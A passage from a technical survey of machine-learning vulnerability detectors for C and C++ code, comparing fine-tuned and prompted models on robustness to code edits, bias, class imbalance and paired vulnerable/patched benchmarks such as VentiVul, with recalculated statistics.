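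Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, used both kinds of change to test six leading fine-tuned detectors. They wrote 11 edits that preserve behaviour and made three comparisons:

- **Edited test data.** They trained each detector on the original code and applied an edit to the test functions. Scores fell.
- **The same edit in training and testing.** They retrained the detector on code with that edit. This recovered 69% of the lost performance on one dataset and 66% on the other.
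- **Different edits in training and testing.** They trained on code with one edit and tested on code with another. This recovered nothing on average, and the losses grew by 30% and 78%.

The third comparison shows that the detectors had mostly adapted to one particular edit, although the second alone would suggest that adding edited examples makes a detector robust. A team that retrains its model on code with renamed variables should therefore not expect it to work well on code with rewritten loops.

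Risse and Böhme also built VulnPatchPairs, a set of about 26,000 functions, half of them vulnerable and half their patched versions. The six detectors, trained on ordinary data, were less accurate on this set, on average, than random guessing. TrapEval later found similar results with newer and larger models.

An evaluation needs to include both irrelevant edits, such as renaming a variable, and patches that fix a vulnerability. A detector that flags everything gives the same answer after a variable is renamed, but it also still flags the code after every patch. A detector could also notice some repairs and still react to irrelevant edits.

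In TrapEval, the edits included random names for functions and parameters, unreachable code, comments and extra blank space. The F1 of the models that gave only a label fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points. For the models that explained their answers, it fell by at most 1.1 points and sometimes rose. The smaller losses are some evidence for training with explanations, but these models also started from lower scores. Pooling seven edits, some of which change only the layout, may also hide larger losses from particular edits.

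The type of edit also mattered in other tests. Li and colleagues tried four ways of rewriting a function's logic, such as writing `b > a` instead of `a < b` or splitting a compound condition into separate branches. Most models lost some performance, though they were moderately robust to reversed comparisons and converted loops. In clone detection, Xu and colleagues found that replacing code or adding redundant code changed trained detectors' scores more than reordering code did.

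Edits to code may also change how readily a detector flags it. The detector in *LLMxCPG* (2025) reads only slices of a program, the lines that seem relevant to a possible flaw. After edits such as renaming parameters and inserting code that never runs, it flagged more functions in PrimeVul, including more safe ones, so its recall rose and its precision fell.

*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports that rewrites of this kind can also mislead current AI agents as they analyse vulnerabilities in whole repositories. Renaming variables was more effective when an agent chose misleading names to suit the surrounding code than when the names came from a fixed rule. Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset is one source of sensitivity to surface features, but prompted systems can also be sensitive to them.

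### Bias and discrimination on Linux flaws

The TrapEval results suggest that some forms of fine-tuning change how often a model answers "vulnerable" without making it much better at telling vulnerable code from patched code. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, measured the two effects separately. They collected the vulnerable and patched code for 417 Linux kernel flaws, giving 834 samples across 74 types of weakness. Two reviewers checked the samples and removed changes unrelated to security.

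Each sample includes the functions and definitions needed to understand the flaw. In CVE-2024-41010, for instance, the kernel used a true-or-false value where it needed a counter, and could keep using memory after releasing it. The function that sets the value looks correct by itself, and the mistake is visible only alongside the type definition, which is in another file.

Zibaeirad and Vieira tested eight models zero-shot. They also fine-tuned three models with LoRA on each of five datasets, which gave 15 fine-tuned versions. Every model judged each sample twice, once without a hint and once with a hint naming the weakness to look for. Declining to answer counted as an error.

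The measure of bias is the accuracy on vulnerable samples minus the accuracy on patched samples, in percentage points. A model that always answers "vulnerable" scores +100, one that always answers "safe" scores −100, and one that guesses evenly scores about 0. A perfect detector also scores 0, so the measure makes sense only alongside balanced accuracy.

The untuned models had strong and opposite biases. On pre-2025 flaws without a hint, GPT-4.1-mini correctly classified 5.7% of the vulnerable samples and 93.6% of the patched ones. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 correctly classified 96.1% and 4.5%, respectively. Both had a balanced accuracy of about 50%. The best untuned model, CodeLlama, averaged 52.1% over all conditions, a lead over guessing small enough to be due to chance. The hints did not help on average.

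The table shows how fine-tuning affected Llama 3.1 8B on the older flaws, without hints. The last two columns are calculated from the two before them.

| Fine-tuning data | Vulnerable samples correct | Patched samples correct | Bias | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 68.2% | −37 | 49.7% |
| MegaVul | 22.0% | 77.7% | −56 | 49.9% |
| PrimeVul | 1.0% | 97.8% | −97 | 49.4% |
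| BigVul | 0.3% | 89.8% | −90 | 45.1% |
| VDISC | 90.4% | 7.3% | +83 | 48.9% |
| Devign | 0% | 4.1% | −4 | 2.1% |

Fine-tuning moved Llama's bias across almost the whole possible range but never improved its discrimination. The Devign version failed differently, giving a usable answer to only about 4% of the prompts. The BigVul version also declined some samples, which lowered its balanced accuracy.

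Zibaeirad and Vieira's results only partly support their conclusion that each model has a stable bias that dominates the effect of fine-tuning. An untuned model's bias was usually similar on older and newer flaws, but fine-tuning often changed it drastically. For Llama, the direction of the change depended on the dataset. The dataset alone did not determine a model's bias, however, because VDISC pushed Llama towards "vulnerable", while Qwen3-4B leaned towards "safe" after training on the same data.

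The results for DeepSeek-R1 are harder to interpret because the untuned version had 7 billion parameters and the fine-tuned ones had 32 billion, so any difference could come from size as well as training. For Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning mainly made the model answer more often. It had the largest apparent gain, with overall accuracy rising from 11.9% to between 40% and 50%, but the untuned model had answered only about a third of the prompts. None of its five versions did clearly better than guessing.

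Small detectors did no better. Zibaeirad and Vieira tested a fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT on the samples short enough for it to read, which were 31% of the older ones and 47% of the newer ones. Its accuracy on these was 50.5% for the older samples and 50.0% for the newer ones. LineVul detected none of the older vulnerable samples and 4% of the newer ones. Neither the small fine-tuned models nor the larger ones, prompted or fine-tuned, could reliably recognise repairs of these Linux flaws.

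### Flaws the models may have seen before

About 60% of the older vulnerabilities in the Linux set appear in at least one of the fine-tuning datasets. Zibaeirad and Vieira found that fine-tuned models had no consistent advantage on vulnerabilities in their training data, though they should have had one if they had memorised individual flaws. Qwen3-4B trained on BigVul, for example, improved by 33 points on vulnerabilities in its training data and by 36 points on the rest.

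One likely reason is that two datasets can list the same CVE but include different functions taken from its repair. Zibaeirad and Vieira checked eight overlapping vulnerabilities from BigVul and found that the vulnerable function was missing from the training portion in every case.

They estimate that 84% of the 281 overlapping samples could not have helped a model memorise the answer, but their counts do not support that figure. They list 88 samples with the wrong weakness type and 49 from BigVul, which together make up at most 137 samples, or 49%. Samples with the wrong weakness type are also still labelled "vulnerable", so some of them could still have helped.

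Comparing results on older flaws with results on those from 2025 gives more direct evidence of whether exposure during pretraining helped the models. The eight untuned models averaged 44.3% on the older set and 44.7% on the newer one, so there was no sign that they had memorized the older answers. Some models' training data could not have included all of those answers, since CodeLlama's data end in about September 2022. These models also performed at chance level, and a stronger model might make better use of what it had memorized.

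Fine-tuning taught some narrow knowledge. The versions trained on VDISC, which labels only five types of weakness, named the exact weakness 27 to 33 percentage points more often for flaws of those types, but they did not improve on others. The gain was measured on just 15 samples, so 33 points means five more correct answers. Training could also erase knowledge. After fine-tuning on Devign, which has no labels for weakness types, Llama's accuracy at placing the 2025 flaws in broad families fell by 49 points.

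### Giving patches more weight in training

If training causes much of the problem, a different training method should improve a small model without making it larger. Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse (2026), in *PatchCon*, tested this with CodeBERT on PairVul-Linux, a dataset of 4,314 pairs of vulnerable and patched code from the Linux kernel.

PatchCon trains the network on two goals at once. One is the usual classification of single functions. The other is contrastive training, in which two functions with the same label count as similar and a vulnerable and a safe function count as different. Each pair of a vulnerable and a safe function adds the following penalty to the loss:

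*penalty = w × ln(1 + e^((s − m) / t))*

Here *s* is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, *m* is a margin and *t* sets how sharply the penalty rises. The weight *w* is 1 for a random pair of vulnerable and safe functions and larger for a function and its own patch. For example, if *m* = 0.5 and *t* = 0.1, a random pair with a similarity of 0.3 adds 0.13 to the penalty, while a patch pair with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 3 adds about 12. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that a model relying on a shortcut would treat as identical.

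PatchCon reached a pair accuracy of 32.6%, compared with 20.6% for the best of the other trained models the researchers reproduced. It roughly matched a method based on GPT-4o at a much lower cost. PatchCon also had the highest pair accuracy among the reproduced models on vulnerabilities absent from its training data.

The improvement is more encouraging than the result of Ievtushenko and colleagues, whose contrastive training raised CodeBERT's overall accuracy by less than one point. However, the two experiments used different data and scores, so comparing them does not show that the extra weight on patches explains the difference. PatchCon also processes long functions in chunks, which lets it use code that CodeBERT would cut off. Although 32.6% is better than guessing, the model still mislabelled at least one member in about two-thirds of the pairs.

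## Vulnerabilities from 2023 and 2024, where fine-tuned models stayed ahead

Fine-tuned vulnerability detectors do poorly on patched code, but they clearly outperformed prompted models at picking vulnerable functions out of mostly unrelated code. Li and colleagues tested both approaches on C and C++ functions from security fixes made between October 2023 and October 2024. The best small model, PDBERT, had a balanced accuracy of 71.3%, and the best prompted model, GPT-4o mini, had 62.7%. Large models did about as well as small ones after fine-tuning, so the lead seems to come from training on the task and hardly at all from model size.

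### Test data newer than the models

Li and colleagues re-split the PrimeVul dataset into about 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for in-distribution testing.

The out-of-distribution test was built from every C and C++ fix on GitHub that the US National Vulnerability Database listed for the chosen period. These fixes yielded 25,536 functions from 99 projects, and 646 of the functions (2.5%) were vulnerable.

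| Data | Vulnerable functions | Other functions |
|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul, full training set | 5,431 | 179,489 |
| PrimeVul, balanced training set | 5,431 | 5,431 |
| PrimeVul test set | 694 | 22,450 |
| New test set, 2023–2024 | 646 | 24,890 |

The full test covered seventeen models: five small code models, nine open models with 6.7 to 34 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini. The fixes came after nearly all of the models' training cutoffs. GPT-4o mini's cutoff is October 2023, so its training data could include only the earliest fixes.

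This shift is milder than the dataset changes that reduced LineVul to guessing. The vulnerabilities are newer, but the programming language is the same and the labels again come from what a security fix changed. Li and colleagues took every qualifying fix, so the new set probably shares some projects with PrimeVul.

### Balanced and imbalanced training data

In PrimeVul's full training set, safe functions outnumber vulnerable ones by 33 to 1. A well-fitted classifier takes that ratio into account when it estimates how likely a function is to be vulnerable:

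*odds of being vulnerable = r × (vulnerable training functions / safe training functions)*

Here *r* is how many times more common the function's features are among vulnerable functions than among safe ones. If *r* is 10, a model trained on balanced data puts the odds that the function is vulnerable at 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. A model trained on the full set puts them at 10 to 33, or 23%. With the usual cut-off of 50%, only the first model flags the function, even though the evidence is the same.

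To measure the effect, Li and colleagues trained each small model twice, once on the full set and once on a balanced set that kept a random 3% of the safe functions. The table shows the average scores of the five small models, in percent.

| Training data | Test set | Accuracy | Recall | True negative rate | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | PrimeVul | 96.5 | 10.6 | 99.1 | 54.9 | 15.2 |
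| Full | New | 97.3 | 2.9 | 99.8 | 51.3 | 5.2 |
| Balanced | PrimeVul | 73.6 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 74.4 | 14.7 |
| Balanced | New | 78.7 | 57.7 | 79.3 | 68.5 | 12.2 |

Accuracy alone makes the models trained on the full set look better than they are, because a program that flagged nothing would be 97.0% accurate on the PrimeVul test set and 97.5% accurate on the new one. All five models did worse than that on PrimeVul, and only PDBERT did better on the new set. There it correctly flagged 25 functions and raised no false alarms, but missed the other 621 vulnerable functions.

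Li and colleagues warn that F1 also tends to favour models trained on imbalanced data. That was true of three of the five models on the PrimeVul test set, but on the new set all five had a higher F1 after balanced training.

The balanced versions lost an average of 5.9 points of balanced accuracy on the new data. This average understates how much worse they became at catching vulnerabilities. Recall fell by almost 18 points, while the true negative rate rose by 6, because the models flagged fewer functions, both vulnerable and safe.

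Balancing the training data may do little more than shift the cut-off for flagging a function as vulnerable. If so, a developer could keep all 184,920 training functions and flag any function with a predicted probability above, say, 3% instead of 50%. The published scores use only one cut-off per model, so readers can't tell from them which version ranks functions better.

Chakraborty and colleagues also trained detectors on equal numbers of vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions, then tested them on realistic data. LineVul found 99% of the vulnerable functions, but only 11% of its warnings were correct. They also report the chance that a detector ranks a random vulnerable function above a random non-vulnerable one, a score that doesn't depend on the cut-off for issuing a warning. The published value for LineVul, 51.4%, cannot be right, because its 99% recall and 99% accuracy on such data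 imply a score of at least 98%.

Skewed training data was already a known problem in 2020, when *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* attributed the low recall of retrained detectors to it. In the datasets involved, as few as 6% of the functions were vulnerable. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection*, compared remedies for two models on nine datasets and found that none was best on every measure. Focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the model classifies poorly, was better for precision. Two losses that give more weight to errors on the rare class improved recall, and repeating random vulnerable samples improved F1.

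Larger models need similar help. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined fine-tuned models of 7 to 15 billion parameters using several standard methods. On imbalanced datasets, only boosting improved the results, mainly by raising recall. Boosting trains models in sequence, each time giving more weight to the samples the previous model got wrong.

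*Direction for Detection* (2024), a survey of the field, recommends removing some safe functions from the training data instead of inventing vulnerable ones, and leaving the test data imbalanced. It also recommends keeping the patched version of every vulnerable function. Li and colleagues selected functions at random, so they must have discarded most of these patched versions, which show most precisely what makes code unsafe.

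### Size and adaptation

Li and colleagues both prompted the large open models and fine-tuned them on the balanced data, so their results separate the effect of model size from the effect of fine-tuning. The table gives balanced accuracy on the new test set, in percent.

| | Fine-tuned | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Small (125 to 220 million parameters) | Average 68.5; PDBERT 71.3 | Not tested |
| Large (6.7 billion or more, or undisclosed) | Average 68.0; DeepSeek-Coder 33B 70.5 | Average 54.4; GPT-4o mini 62.7; GPT-4 60.0 |

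Fine-tuning raised the average score of the nine open models from 53.1% with prompts to 68.0%, and every model gained at least 9 points. Size made almost no difference among the fine-tuned models. With 646 vulnerable functions, each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so PDBERT and DeepSeek-Coder are effectively tied, but their lead over GPT-4o mini is too large to be due to chance.

Within a model family, more parameters sometimes helped. DeepSeek-Coder improved from 69.0% at 6.7 billion parameters to 70.5% at 33 billion, but CodeLlama fell from 69.5% at 7 billion to 65.7% at 34 billion. Li and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on a fairly small dataset overwrote some of CodeLlama's general knowledge. They also used the same learning rate and number of training passes for every model, which may have been a poor fit for the largest CodeLlama.

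Pretraining mattered more than size among the small models. PDBERT scored 71.3% and CodeBERT 67.0%, although both have 125 million parameters. Li and colleagues attribute PDBERT's lead to its pretraining on program dependencies.

None of these detectors would be easy to use. PDBERT flagged about 4,900 functions, of which 391 were vulnerable, or about one in 12. GPT-4o mini caught more vulnerable functions, 478, but it flagged about 12,600 in total, so a reviewer would have to read about 26 functions for each vulnerable one.

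### Prompted models that flagged almost everything

Five of the twelve prompted models did no better than guessing because they labeled nearly every function vulnerable. The table compares them with the two best GPT models.

| Prompted model | Vulnerable functions flagged | Other functions flagged | Balanced accuracy | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 13B | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 68.4% |
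| CodeLlama 7B | 99.7% | 99.9% | 49.9% | 69.5% |
| WizardCoder 15B | 98.0% | 99.98% | 49.0% | 65.5% |
| StarChat-β 16B | 93.5% | 93.0% | 50.3% | 66.5% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 90.9% | 87.7% | 51.6% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.0% | 48.7% | 62.7% | – |
| GPT-4 | 58.8% | 38.8% | 60.0% | – |

Li and colleagues think that CodeLlama reacts too strongly to certain words in the prompt. All five models improved to between 65% and 70% after fine-tuning, so they had learned something useful for the task in pretraining that the prompt did not bring out. Excluding these five raises the prompted average only to 57.5%, still about 11 points below the fine-tuned models.

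### Possible biases in the comparison

Both groups of models were tested on the same data. CodeLlama 13B flagged every function as vulnerable, so its precision of 2.53% equals the share of vulnerable functions in its test data (646 of 25,536). The accuracy, recall and true negative rate of the fine-tuned models imply the same share. GPT-4's published true negative rate of 65.17% doesn't fit its other scores and is probably a misprint for 61.17%, the value used for the table above.

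The way Li and colleagues chose prompts favoured the prompted models. They tried four versions of the input: the code alone, the code's syntax tree written out as text, the code with a list of the functions it calls, and the code with a description of its data flow. They tested each version zero-shot and few-shot, then reported the best of the eight results on the test set, so the reported score is partly luck. The fine-tuned models had a similar advantage, since the researchers chose balanced training after seeing test results, but they were choosing between only two options.

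GPT-4o mini's 62.7% came from a few-shot prompt that listed function calls. The best zero-shot score was 61.4%, about 10 points below PDBERT, and came from DeepSeek-Coder 33B with a prompt that described data flow. DeepSeek-Coder's scores ranged from 34.0% to 61.4% depending on the prompt. On plain code, adding examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o mini's score from 59.4% to 62.1% but lowered DeepSeek-Coder's from 56.4% to 39.5%.

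Scores that far below 50% are suspicious. GPT-3.5 fell to 21.6% when its few-shot prompt used syntax trees. If those were real yes-or-no answers, reversing them would give a balanced accuracy of 78.4%, better than PDBERT's. More likely, the model often gave neither answer and the scoring counted this as an error. Some of the prompted results would then reflect how well models followed the answer format as well as how well they found flaws.

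The prompted models probably did worse because they had to answer "Yes" or "No" immediately, without working through the code first. Most of them are also old. GPT-4's training data, for example, end in September 2021. Li and colleagues later added GPT-5 Mini, a small model that reasons before answering, and tested it on fixes from July 2024 onwards, after its training cutoff. It beat GPT-4o mini but trailed most of the fine-tuned models. One small reasoning model is weak evidence about stronger ones, so the result applies mainly to older models that answer immediately.

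The test set also suited what fine-tuning teaches. If each of the 646 vulnerable functions has one patched version, patched functions make up less than 3% of the 24,890 safe functions. A detector could wrongly flag all of them and hardly lower its score. It could therefore do well by recognising the kind of function that tends to need security fixes. Fine-tuned models made mistakes by doing this when their test data consisted of patches. A fine-tuned model has 5,431 examples of such functions to learn from, while a zero-shot prompt contains none. That knowledge helps reviewers decide which code to check first, even if the detector has not found the flaw.

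### What the fine-tuned models relied on

Li and colleagues tested whether the best-performing models relied on any of several shortcuts. They first replaced variable names, parameter names and text strings with placeholders such as `VAR0`. Balanced accuracy fell by only 1% on average, so these models were not simply matching keywords. Names did have some influence, since the models raised fewer false alarms and missed more flaws after the change.

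Changes to layout and structure lowered performance more. Removing line breaks from the test code, which rarely affects what a C program does, reduced PDBERT's performance by about 6.9%. Reversing a condition and swapping its two branches lowered the models' performance by 15.8% on average. UniXcoder lost only 0.1% across all the rewrites, perhaps because part of its pretraining trains it to give similar vectors to different versions of the same code.

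The models' recall also varied by type of flaw. On the PrimeVul test set, they were good at finding missing buffer size checks. They more often missed access permission errors, which depend on the rules of the whole program, and null pointers, which often come from another function.

The small models also struggled with patches partly because most of them read only the first 512 tokens. In 1,473 of 5,480 PrimeVul pairs (27%), the vulnerable and patched functions are identical up to that point, so the models are trained on the same text with opposite labels. To avoid this, Li and colleagues kept only lines with features such as function calls, pointers or arithmetic, plus the code connected to them. This improved the small models' performance on paired functions by an average of 4%.

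### Other comparisons of fine-tuning and prompting

An earlier comparison shows that a fine-tuned model can fail badly when its training data contain a shortcut. Guo, Patsakis and colleagues (*Outside the Comfort Zone*, 2024) fine-tuned CodeBERT and two models of about 7 billion parameters on their own dataset. Its 6,766 vulnerable functions came from GitHub projects with known vulnerabilities and its 6,766 safe ones from DiverseVul, so a model could separate the classes by recognising where a function came from. The table gives balanced accuracy on held-out functions and on Lin2017, an older dataset, calculated from the published recall for each class.

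| Model | Own dataset | Lin2017 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 71.5% | 79.4% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 87.5% | 53.8% |
| CodeLlama 7B, fine-tuned | 97.2% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 60.1% | 59.6% |

CodeLlama went from nearly perfect results to flagging almost every function as vulnerable. GPT-4's results barely changed, and it overtook both of the larger fine-tuned models on Lin2017. The clone tests with new functionalities showed the same pattern. Guo, Patsakis and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning lets smaller models beat larger ones only in the setting they were trained for.

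CodeBERT is an exception, because it beat GPT-4 on both datasets. But Lin2017 has only 44 vulnerable functions, and all three fine-tuned models scored between 49% and 53% on two other datasets, Devign and Choi2017. The researchers did not run GPT-4 on those two, to save money. They also seem to have tested the untuned open models with an untrained classification layer instead of a written question. If so, GPT-4 was the only properly prompted model in the study.

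More recent evidence is divided. *Llama-based source code vulnerability detection* (2025) supports the findings of Li and colleagues. In its tests, Llama did poorly with zero-shot and few-shot prompts, while a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters could match or beat existing detectors. The paper suggests that examples in a prompt mostly show a model how to format its answer and cannot supply missing knowledge.

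By contrast, *Retrieval-Augmented Few-Shot Prompting Versus Fine-Tuning for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that an untuned Gemini 1.5 Flash outperformed a fine-tuned one when its prompt contained labelled examples similar to the code under test. Both were tested on a dataset where each sample can have several labels, and the fine-tuned model reached an F1 of 59.3%. Careful selection may explain why these examples helped more than the random ones Li and colleagues used. The method needs no training, but it still depends on a stock of labelled vulnerabilities that resemble the new code.

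## Linux and Chromium vulnerabilities disclosed from May 2025

Fine-tuned detectors outperformed prompted language models on the 2023–2024 flaws, but that test contained few patched functions. A newer test by Lu and Lagaisse pairs every vulnerable function with its patched version. No fine-tuned detector or prompted language model labelled more than 6% of these pairs correctly. Most F1 scores were close to the score from flagging every function as vulnerable, so they give little reason to prefer either approach.

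The test set, VentiVul, covers 200 publicly recorded flaws in the Linux kernel and in Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser.

### Collecting the pairs by hand

Lu and Lagaisse began with the Linux CVE reports for May 2025. They kept those that pointed to a commit with detailed code changes and a message that clearly described a security fix. They left out reports about historical issues and looked for flaws with different root causes. This gave them 20 flaws. For each one, they copied the affected functions from the project's history as they were before and after the fix.

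The final version adds Chromium and has 263 pairs. There are more pairs than flaws because some fixes change several functions. The published percentages imply that each project supplied 100 flaws, with 116 pairs from Linux and 147 from Chromium.

A typical fix in the much larger collection in *Beyond the Diff* changes only two statements, and some in VentiVul are smaller. One Linux fix, the `sizeof` repair shown at the start, adds a single asterisk. According to MITRE's official record of that flaw, *CVE-2025-37791* (2025), the correct size is one byte, whereas a pointer takes up eight on a 64-bit machine.

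VentiVul supports two tests. In the whole-file test, a detector classifies all 13,326 functions from the affected files, of which 263 (2%) are vulnerable. In the pair test, it classifies each vulnerable function and its patched version separately. Besides F1 and pair accuracy, Lu and Lagaisse report a detection rate, the share of flaws for which a detector flags at least one vulnerable function.

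The labels are more reliable in the pair test because people checked both versions. The whole-file test treats all other functions in a file as safe, although some may contain flaws that nobody has reported.

"Vulnerable" also has a broad meaning in the Linux half. The Linux kernel documentation describes the team that assigns CVE numbers as "overly cautious", because almost any kernel bug might be exploitable and exploitability is often unclear when a developer fixes the bug. Some of the Linux pairs may therefore show ordinary bugs whose effect on security is uncertain.

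Contamination is possible even though the language models came out before the disclosures. The kernel team assigns CVE numbers to fixes as part of its release process, so a fix can be public before its CVE report. But leaked answers would normally raise scores, and the scores here are very low.

### Eight trained detectors and four prompted models

Lu and Lagaisse reused two detectors from their cross-dataset experiment, ReVeal and LineVul (the fine-tuned CodeBERT). They used four versions of each, trained separately on Juliet, Devign, BigVul and ICVul, and did no further training on Linux or Chromium.

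The prompted models were Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mistral-Small-24B. All four have open weights and between 16 and 32 billion parameters. Each model received one function at a time with a zero-shot instruction, a few-shot prompt, or an instruction to work through a list of security questions. The questions included whether the code sanitises its input and whether the function alone provides enough evidence for a verdict.

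In the third prompt, Lu and Lagaisse asked the model to return exactly one JSON object (a short structured record) containing the label, which left little room for written reasoning. They also limited answers to 384 tokens and turned off the reasoning mode that some models use to work through a problem before answering.

Judging by its scores, ReVeal was apparently tested on only 131 of the 263 pairs and 111 of the 200 flaws, and only 14 of those flaws are from Chromium. Lu and Lagaisse mention that some detectors' preprocessing discards functions it cannot convert, which probably explains the smaller test set. ReVeal's results therefore mostly reflect its performance on Linux and are not directly comparable with LineVul's.

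### Scores of the trained detectors

The table gives the results in percent. Balanced accuracy is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Detector and training data | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Flaws detected | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeal, Juliet | 4.0 | 54 | 63.1 | 4.6 |
| ReVeal, Devign | 3.9 | 55 | 99.1 | 0.8 |
| ReVeal, BigVul | 8.7 | 58 | 27.0 | 5.3 |
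| ReVeal, ICVul | 3.5 | 49 | 94.6 | 0 |
| LineVul, Juliet | 4.4 | 55 | 82.0 | 1.5 |
| LineVul, Devign | 3.9 | 51 | 100 | 0 |
| LineVul, BigVul | 6.9 | 59 | 38.0 | 2.3 |
| LineVul, ICVul | 4.3 | 54 | 73.0 | 5.3 |

An F1 near 4 looks terrible, but with so few vulnerable functions it is roughly what a detector gets without reading the code. A program that flagged all 13,326 functions would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 263 / 13,326 = 1.97%, which gives:

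*F1 = 2 × 1.97 × 100 / (1.97 + 100) = 3.9%*

Flagging a random half of the functions would give about 3.8, and flagging a random tenth about 3.3. On ReVeal's smaller test, where vulnerable functions are slightly rarer, flagging everything would give about 3.5. Six of the eight trained detectors are within a point of these values.

LineVul trained on Devign is the extreme case, flagging all but about 190 of the 13,326 functions. It caught all 200 flaws but also flagged all 263 patched versions, so it got no pair right. A program that labelled every function vulnerable would have the same detection rate and pair accuracy, and almost the same F1.

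The two detectors trained on BigVul did better. A function flagged by ReVeal was about three times as likely to be vulnerable as one picked at random, and a function flagged by LineVul was about twice as likely. Still, about 95% of the warnings were false.

Part of LineVul's gain may come from recognising which project the code belongs to. After training on BigVul, it detected 76% of the Chromium flaws and none of the Linux ones. The version trained on ICVul detected 50% of the Chromium flaws and 96% of the Linux ones. BigVul contains Chromium code, so the detector trained on it could have learned to flag features common in that project. If vulnerable functions are more frequent in the Chromium files than in the Linux ones, flagging Chromium code would raise precision even if the detector could not tell vulnerable functions from safe ones.

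That ICVul version also had the best pair accuracy of the LineVul versions, with 14 correct pairs (5%). It flagged 171 of the vulnerable functions, but it also flagged the patched function in 157 of those pairs. Flagging functions at random at the same rate would have gotten about 23% of pairs right. Its accuracy was low because it usually gave both functions in a pair the same label, as CodeBERT did on pairs from new projects.

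Zibaeirad and Vieira found much the same for ReVeal on their own Linux pairs. On samples short enough for the older detectors to process, ReVeal flagged 14% of the vulnerable code from before 2025 and 4% of that from 2025, with accuracy just below 50% on both. The rule-based scanner Semgrep found almost none of the flaws in the full set, so this Linux code is hard for conventional tools as well.

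### Scores of the prompted models

Each cell gives F1, then the share of flaws detected, then pair accuracy, all in percent. Unusable answers count as errors.

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Security questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 3.7 / 9 / 3.0 | 3.0 / 7.5 / 2.7 | 3.0 / 14.5 / 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 4.3 / 34 / 5.7 | 3.6 / 7.5 / 1.5 | 4.9 / 23.5 / 4.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.1 / 5 / 1.1 | 0.8 / 1 / 0.4 | 1.4 / 7.5 / 1.9 |
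| Mistral-Small-24B | 4.1 / 20 / 4.2 | 5.4 / 46 / 5.8 | 4.7 / 8.5 / 1.5 |

With zero-shot prompts, the models detected 5% to 34% of the flaws, fewer than most of the trained detectors. But they also flagged fewer functions, and their F1 scores of 3.1 to 4.3 are again what random flagging would produce. Mistral, prompted with examples, had the best result of the prompted models, with 15 correct pairs. LineVul trained on ICVul had 14, and a difference of one pair is no evidence that either approach is better.

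Adding examples to the prompt raised Mistral's detection rate from 20% to 46% but lowered DeepSeek's from 34% to 7.5% and cut DeepSeek's pair accuracy by about three-quarters. The examples seem to have changed how readily each model answers "vulnerable", much as fine-tuning did in the experiments on bias.

Unusable answers explain some of the low F1 scores but not the low pair accuracy. When Lu and Lagaisse excluded these answers, Qwen2.5-Coder's F1 with the security questions rose from 3.0 to 8.2 and Qwen3's from 1.4 to 5.7, but their pair accuracies rose only to 1.7% and 2.5%. DeepSeek and Mistral nearly always answered in the required format, and their scores hardly changed.

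### Larger models and longer answers

VentiVul is good evidence that these trained detectors do not recognise repairs in new Linux and Chromium code. It also shows that a detector of any size can catch most flaws without skill, simply by flagging most code. The result for prompted models is narrower because it covers only mid-sized models that had to answer almost immediately.

An earlier version of the experiment tested stronger models, but only on the first 25 Linux pairs. GPT-5 got 6 pairs right, GPT-4o 5, o3-mini 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1, while the best trained detector got 3. Lu and Lagaisse concluded at the time that language models were better at recognising patches, but 25 pairs are too few to settle the question. GPT-5 flagged 14 of the 25 vulnerable functions, and flagging functions at random at that rate would also get about 6 pairs right on average.

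A larger experiment suggests that stronger models have a slight ability to recognise repairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, prompted seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, on six sets of C and C++ function pairs. Each model judged every function three times, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer, and the majority verdict counted. Pair accuracy was between 6% and 25% in all 42 combinations of model and test set.

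They also counted reversed pairs, in which a model flags the patched version and clears the vulnerable one. A model that guesses should produce as many reversed pairs as correct ones. On the largest set, Opus 4.8 got 17.7% of pairs right and reversed only 1.9%, so it was clearly responding to some of the patches. Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, got 20.7% right but reversed 11.2%. Lu and Lagaisse's published scores do not include reversed pairs, so it is unclear whether the few correct pairs in VentiVul reflect any skill.

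F1 would not have shown most of this. Across the 42 combinations, it correlated strongly with the share of pairs in which a model flagged both versions (0.86) but only weakly with pair accuracy (0.16). GPT-5.2 had the highest or joint highest F1 on five of the six sets, yet on the largest set it flagged both versions in 82% of pairs and got only 11% of pairs right.

The limit on answer length probably matters less than it seems, at least for models that can give a verdict within it. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, GPT-5.2 failed to reach a verdict in 19% of its answers. On the 90 pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk used to compare limits, raising the limit to 32,768 tokens increased pair accuracy from 6.7% to 8.9%, which could be chance. They did not test a limit as low as 384 tokens. Their pairs are also mostly older and public, so some models may have trained on the fixes, and Opus 4.8 might not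 do as well on VentiVul.

### Evidence outside the function

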